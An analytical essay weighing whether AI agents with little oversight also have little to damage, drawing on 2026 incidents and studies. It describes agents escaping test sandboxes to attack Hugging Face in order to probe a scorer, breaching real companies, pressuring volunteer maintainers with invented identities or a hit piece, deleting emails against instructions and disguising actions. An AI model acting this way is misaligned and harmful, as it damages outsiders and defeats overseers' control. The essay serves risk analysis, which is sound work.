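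Human fraud provides a rough check on the idea that small organizations, which tend to have less oversight, also lose less. Among the victim organizations in ACFE's cases, 24 percent of those with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline for reporting misconduct, compared with 85 percent of larger ones, and 17 percent monitored their data for signs of fraud, compared with 58 percent. Yet the smallest organizations had the highest median loss, $126,000, just above the $123,000 at organizations with at least 10,000 employees.

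When ACFE sorts victims by revenue, however, the median loss is $145,000 at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue and $100,000 at those with less than $50 million. That supports a discount for small organizations of about 30 percent, not 90 percent. The true difference may be larger, because the report covers only cases that professional examiners investigated, and a small firm may not pay for an investigation unless the loss is large. The figures also describe human fraudsters looking for money to steal, and an agent that misbehaves may not be after money at all.

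The same dollar loss also matters more to a small firm. A loss of $126,000 may bankrupt a company of ten people but hardly affect one of 10,000. An analyst who adds up losses in dollars counts the two equally, so the measure of severity should depend on whether the question is the total cost to society or the danger to each operator.

A defender of the third premise can point out that small operators often rely on larger institutions. PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup until its cloud provider restored the deleted data, and banks can block or reverse some payments. These outside safeguards can make harm much less severe than the agent's permissions suggest, and simulated companies rarely include them. But they protect some assets better than others, since a provider can restore deleted records but can't take back records an agent has sent to a stranger.

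Most thin settings may well have nothing like a production database, but the few exceptions could still keep the average harm high if the damage in them is large enough. The third premise supports a tenfold discount only if access to high-stakes systems is both uncommon in thin settings and limited in the damage it allows.

### Unapproved agents in large companies

Oversight can also disappear inside a large company while the stakes stay high. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers agents that employees install on work computers without approval. Such an agent has the same privileges as the employee and may run on a machine that holds passwords and source code. It can also install software or schedule further tasks by itself. If something goes wrong, the company may be unable to tell which agent caused it.

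A usage survey would probably count these hours under a large, well-governed company, even though the company's reviewers can't watch an agent they don't know exists. Sorting deployments by employer would therefore put some of the most dangerous unmonitored hours in thick settings and make the negative association between lack of oversight and severity look stronger than it is.

The company may still have general defenses that also apply to unapproved agents, such as limits on what each employee can access and filters on network traffic. The paper also presents software for finding such agents, with the caveat that a determined employee who controls the machine can still hide one. The remaining risk then depends on how much that employee's account can reach.

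### Ordinary obstacles as provocations

The second premise is most convincing for the provocations in the best-known tests, such as an executive's affair, which few agents working alone overnight would discover. But an agent may also misbehave because the permitted way of finishing its task is slow, expensive or blocked. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists such pressures, including tight budgets, incomplete information and rules that don't fit the situation, all of which can occur in a thin setting.

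*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested whether agents misbehave without provocation. It gave five models legitimate simulated tasks such as sorting email, arranging meetings and releasing software. The tasks involved no attacker and no threat to the agent, and there was always a permitted way to finish each one.

The researchers varied three features of the task. Some runs added urgency, such as an approaching deadline. In some, the software that summarized the agent's earlier work left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. In others, a forbidden action became possible partway through, such as deleting messages when the agent was supposed to sort them.

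When the summary omitted the limits and a forbidden action was available, the rate of forbidden actions reached 55 percent. Forbidden actions were concentrated in these runs whether or not the task was urgent. In ten more kinds of work, the rate was 62 percent under the same conditions and zero when the researchers restored the limits. Shortening the history did not cause the problem by itself, since in a comparison across four kinds of work, the rate was zero when summaries kept the limits and 87 percent when they omitted them.

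Unlike most blackmail tests, this one counted only actions that had an effect in the simulated environment, not blocked attempts. It also suggests how a thin setting could make misbehavior more likely. An agent that works all night builds up a long history, which its software is more likely to summarize. If the operator has no written policy outside that history, the agent can't look up a limit that the summary left out.

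A defender can reply that an agent acting on incomplete instructions is very different from one that blackmails its manager. The researchers deleted the limits on purpose, and the study doesn't report how often real summaries lose them, so the 55 percent is also a rate for a test scenario only. Even a one-person firm could prevent this omission with software that repeats the limits in every summary. Some of the forbidden actions were minor, such as moving a meeting, but others involved financial commitments or access privileges.

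That reply reduces the threat from this cause, but written limits don't always work. The founder of PocketOS said his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules when the agent deleted the database.

Thick settings may also have more obstacles than thin ones. An agent at a bank faces denied permissions, approval queues and detailed rules, while a founder may give an agent unrestricted access so that nothing blocks it. The second premise could then be right about ordinary obstacles as well as drastic provocations. But every obstacle in a thick setting may also be a safeguard, and removing it lets an agent do more damage by mistake.

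Mild pressures could lead to more harmful acts than dramatic ones because they are more frequent. Suppose an agent meets a threat of replacement once in 10,000 hours and responds harmfully 40 percent of the time. It meets an ordinary obstacle once in 100 hours and responds harmfully 1 percent of the time. Over 10,000 hours, the threat leads to 0.4 harmful acts on average and the obstacles lead to one. Removing every executive and secret from the setting would prevent fewer than a third of these acts. Whether it prevented most of the damage would depend on how severe each kind of act is.

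### Harm to people outside the setting

An agent with an email account, a browser or a payment tool can affect people its operator has never met, but the third premise also assumes that an agent can harm only what is in its own setting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 81 incidents, includes a category for agents that acted on people or matters outside the user's request. In 36 of the incidents, agents kept working without user input at each step, so people had fewer chances to intervene before an action took effect.

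In the PocketOS case, the operator's losses were only part of the total. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. An operator who estimated severity from its own losses would leave out those of its customers.

Outsiders often have their own safeguards, and the defender can fairly count them. If a hobbyist's agent tries to break into a bank, it has to get past the bank's security team. The miss probability should then account for reviewers at the target as well as at the operator, and it may be low even though the hobbyist isn't watching the agent. This reply works best when the target is a large organization. A private person who receives a threatening email has no security team, and the agent's own setting offers no protection either.

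### Small harms that nobody notices

Some harms start small and grow until someone stops them. Suppose an agent makes a recurring billing error that costs customers $20 a day. A weekly review limits the loss to $140, but if nobody checks for a year, the loss reaches $7,300. In this example, the lack of oversight directly makes the harm more severe, so the first premise works against the third.

Human fraud often lasts a long time too. A typical case in ACFE's study went undetected for 12 months. The median was eight months at organizations with surprise audits and 16 months at those without, although the audited organizations may have been better run in other ways. Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, whom a founder working alone doesn't have.

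The defender's best answer is that slow harms are often reversible. A company can refund its customers once it finds the billing error, and each day gives someone another chance to notice it. Customers and suppliers, who provided almost a third of the tips in the fraud cases, may complain even if the operator never checks. But a refund requires a record of which customers were overcharged, and a thin setting may not have one.

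## What the incidents of 2026 show about unattended agents

Several incidents in 2026 were serious, and the best-documented ones show where the argument that agents with little oversight also have little to damage is wrong. In the largest of these, thick organizations ran agents in settings with little oversight.

### Two agents run by individuals

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a small code contribution from an account linked to "MJ Rathbun". The project accepts new code only if a person who understands the change is involved. Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messages, files and scheduled tasks. Willison (2026) describes how the agent replied to the rejection with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

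The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces a later statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several companies' models, so no provider could see everything it did. The operator supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

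The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file. The file's only firm rules were not to be obnoxious and not to leak private information, and it contained no instruction to attack anyone.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Nobody has logs of what the agent did outside the code-hosting site GitHub, so outsiders can't settle the question. Lynch and colleagues nevertheless treat the case as a real-world warning sign for the behavior they study in simulations.

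The agent had no valuable assets of its own to damage, but it could try to shame a maintainer of widely used software. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying the software has about 130 million downloads a month. If the maintainer had given in, the harm would probably have been small, since the contribution was a minor speed improvement. The same pressure to accept a harmful change could have affected far more people.

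The other February case fits the argument for low stakes much better. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was using. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

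The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from there to an inbox too large for her instructions. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects", so the software may have dropped her instruction when it shortened the agent's history, as in the experiment by Ying and colleagues.

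Yue's trial also shows that a thin test can understate misbehavior, while critics of the blackmail tests mostly worry about overstatement. The agent followed her instruction when there were few emails and broke it when there were many. But the damage was limited to her own inbox, and she was there to cut it short.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from the AI research organization METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members carried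 out with a colleague from Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had to break into a program through a particular flaw that was impossible to exploit in the required way. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents had already worked out the answers but held back because they believed the scorer would check how the answers were obtained. METR understands that OpenAI never built that check, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating. It also involved no threat of replacement and no executive with a secret.

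The agents encouraged one another. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments posted on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. As in the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, working in a group did not reliably restrain an agent.

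Hugging Face's production systems were compromised between July 11 and 13, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19. The attack had wound down by then because many agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR doesn't know. OpenAI has security specialists and its own monitoring models, but for several days none of them stopped the agents.

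METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR did not see that report in advance or check its claims.

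### Three companies breached from test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations.

The runs took place in simulated networks that an outside company, Irregular, helped provide. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

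In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

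The models differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that it was attacking a real system, and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that differed in many ways.

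Here, the belief that everything was simulated helped make an attack on a real company seem acceptable. This differs from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model behaves better in tests than at work. An agent too ready to think it is in a test could therefore look safe in a blackmail scenario and still be dangerous when it can reach real systems.

Nobody was watching these runs closely enough to intervene. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

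### Live-internet actions at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience that same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking exercises. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

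In the most serious episode, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. As in the matplotlib case, the agent put pressure on a volunteer who could block it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

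AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned behavior began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

The exercise was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went beyond what was permitted in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

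In a review published after the episode, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was very hard to divert once the attack had begun, even when Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). This makes a simple misunderstanding about the simulation a less convincing explanation. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

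### Live agents with few rules

We can't learn much about an agent that manages a calendar from one told to break into computers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents with more ordinary tools. For two weeks in February, 20 researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents that had email, group chat, permanent storage and unrestricted use of a command line. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly.

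The researchers tried to make the agents fail and found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed a drastic alternative. After the researcher approved it twice, the agent disabled its own email access without properly checking that the secret was gone.

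An agent with a public email address can hear from anyone, including people outside its organization. The second premise, that an agent in a thin setting has few people around to provoke it, may therefore not hold for such an agent. In this incident, the request came from a stranger, and the agent acted destructively because it lacked a tool it needed to fulfill the request.

The study also found that people initiated most of the agents' actions, even though the agents could run around the clock. The agents rarely used their scheduling tools unless an owner told them to, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. If other OpenClaw agents behave this way, they could do harm in far fewer hours than they are switched on, which favors a lower estimate of the risk. MJ Rathbun's operator, however, had told it to schedule almost everything itself,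 and its rejected contribution, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such vulnerabilities exist, and say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. People trying to break an agent provoke it far more often than most real correspondents would.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Operator | Agent's surroundings | Provocation | Who bore the harm | How it came to light |
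|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | One anonymous person | Isolated machine with its own accounts and web access | Rejected contribution | A volunteer outside the setting | The agent posted a link |
| Yue's inbox | One person | A large inbox | None known; it may have lost an instruction | The operator | She saw it happen |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Test sandboxes | Impossible tasks | An outside company | OpenAI noticed internal activity days after the attack |
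| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic and Irregular | Simulated networks with an unintended connection | Targets that were hard to reach | Three outside organizations | Review of old runs |
| AISI's tests | A government institute | Simulated networks with permitted internet access | A hard and sometimes misdescribed task | Outsiders, with no confirmed damage | General security monitoring |
| *Agents of Chaos*, email case | A research team | Email, chat and few restrictions | A stranger's request and a missing tool | The agent's owner | The researchers were observing |

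Thick organizations ran the agents in all three cases that involved hacking. An analyst who sorted the incidents by operator would conclude that most of the danger lay in well-staffed institutions, while one who sorted the same incidents by the agents' surroundings would blame bare environments. The agents met their obstacles in the sandbox, where the operator's lawyers and managers had little influence on what the agents did next. The operator's size mattered more later, when AISI could shut everything down within an hour and Anthropic could search its records.

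Most of the provocations were obstacles to finishing a task. This weakens the second premise, which is about executives, secrets and threats of replacement. It also suggests the simple safeguard of letting agents report a broken task and stop without penalty, which would give them less reason to look for a way around the obstacle. Francesca Gomez's escalation channel greatly reduced blackmail, but nobody has shown that a similar channel would have prevented these attacks.

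The third premise fails most clearly in Anthropic's tests. The networks contained only invented data, so they seemed to hold nothing worth harming, and the operator believed they were sealed, but the damage happened outside them. Anthropic concludes that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment with no sensitive information. An analyst estimating severity should therefore ask what the agent can reach if the operator is wrong about its permissions.

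The low-stakes argument still has a good defense. These were hacking tests of unusually capable models, often with the normal safeguards switched off, and a hobbyist's photo-sorting agent isn't asked to hack anything. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior it found. The confirmed damage was also smaller than the conduct might suggest, partly because a maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's case and the public registry automatically removed Claude's package.

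But those outside defenses were uneven. A volunteer caught an attack on an open-source project, while two companies didn't notice that an agent had been inside their systems. In October, India's cybersecurity agency reported that AI models under test had entered Indian organizations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the organizations had detected the intrusions, and the AI companies reported every case, according to Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). An analyst who assumes a low miss probability at the target therefore needs to justify it, even when the target is a company.

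### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. AISI's 10 out of 122 are about one in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. The two rates can't be compared directly as measures of how dangerous the agents were. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had a live connection. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, while AISI included other unsanctioned actions.

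Neither figure is a rate per agent-hour, because a run can last minutes or days, and the Hugging Face case doesn't provide one either. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 100,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 0.7 to 3.5 percent of those launched, but METR omitted some figures about scale from its report at OpenAI's request.

The events within each case were also linked. The 700 agents shared a message board, four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company, and later agents in AISI's tests found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The usual confidence interval for 10 runs out of 122 is about 4 to 14 percent, but it is calculated as if each run were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

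General collections of incidents don't include the total hours agents worked, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 cases by August 2026 in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That would be one incident per 500,000 agent-hours if the agents behind those cases had worked for 22 million hours, about what one Anthropic platform runs in a month, but one per 50 million if they had worked for 2.2 billion.

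Collections can also disagree about a single event. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that Yue lost hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists an attempted deletion, so an analyst could code the event as a loss or as a near miss. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a dataset of misbehavior outside the laboratory that includes the Rathbun case and a mass deletion of emails that may be Yue's. Adding several collections together might therefore count some events twice.

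A more serious problem is that people find incidents where they look for them. Anthropic's April breaches would probably still be unknown if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted a search. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. Someone has to examine an agent's work to find a case like that, so a founder who never opens the logs would not know to report it.

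Suppose laboratories and one-person firms each have 100 incidents caused by their agents. If the laboratories discover and disclose 90 of theirs and the one-person firms only 5, the public record will contain 18 times as many from laboratories. The number of publicly known incidents at one-person firms is therefore almost no evidence about how safe those firms are. The matplotlib case became public because the agent announced its own actions, which a more secretive agent would not have done.

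The recorded incidents also come disproportionately from tests and training. Testers give agents hard problems, remove safeguards and choose the most capable models, which makes serious incidents more likely per hour than in ordinary work. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But ordinary work probably gets much less scrutiny than a laboratory's test transcripts, so the lack of reports is only weak reassurance.

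The breaches from Anthropic's simulated networks include several clear counterexamples to the claim that bare surroundings always mean low stakes. To estimate how often the claim fails, we would also need to know how many similar environments ran without incident, for how many hours, and what their agents could reach. These cases could be rare exceptions, and the covariance between lack of oversight and severity could still be negative across all deployments.

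Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a usable rate, because Anthropic searched a defined set of runs and reported how many it searched. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If companies also recorded how long each run lasted, whether anyone could have stopped it and what the agent had access to, a search like Anthropic's could produce a rate per unmonitored agent-hour. Model providers would have to run the search on a random sample of ordinary customers' sessions, with the customers' permission, since few small operators could do it themselves.
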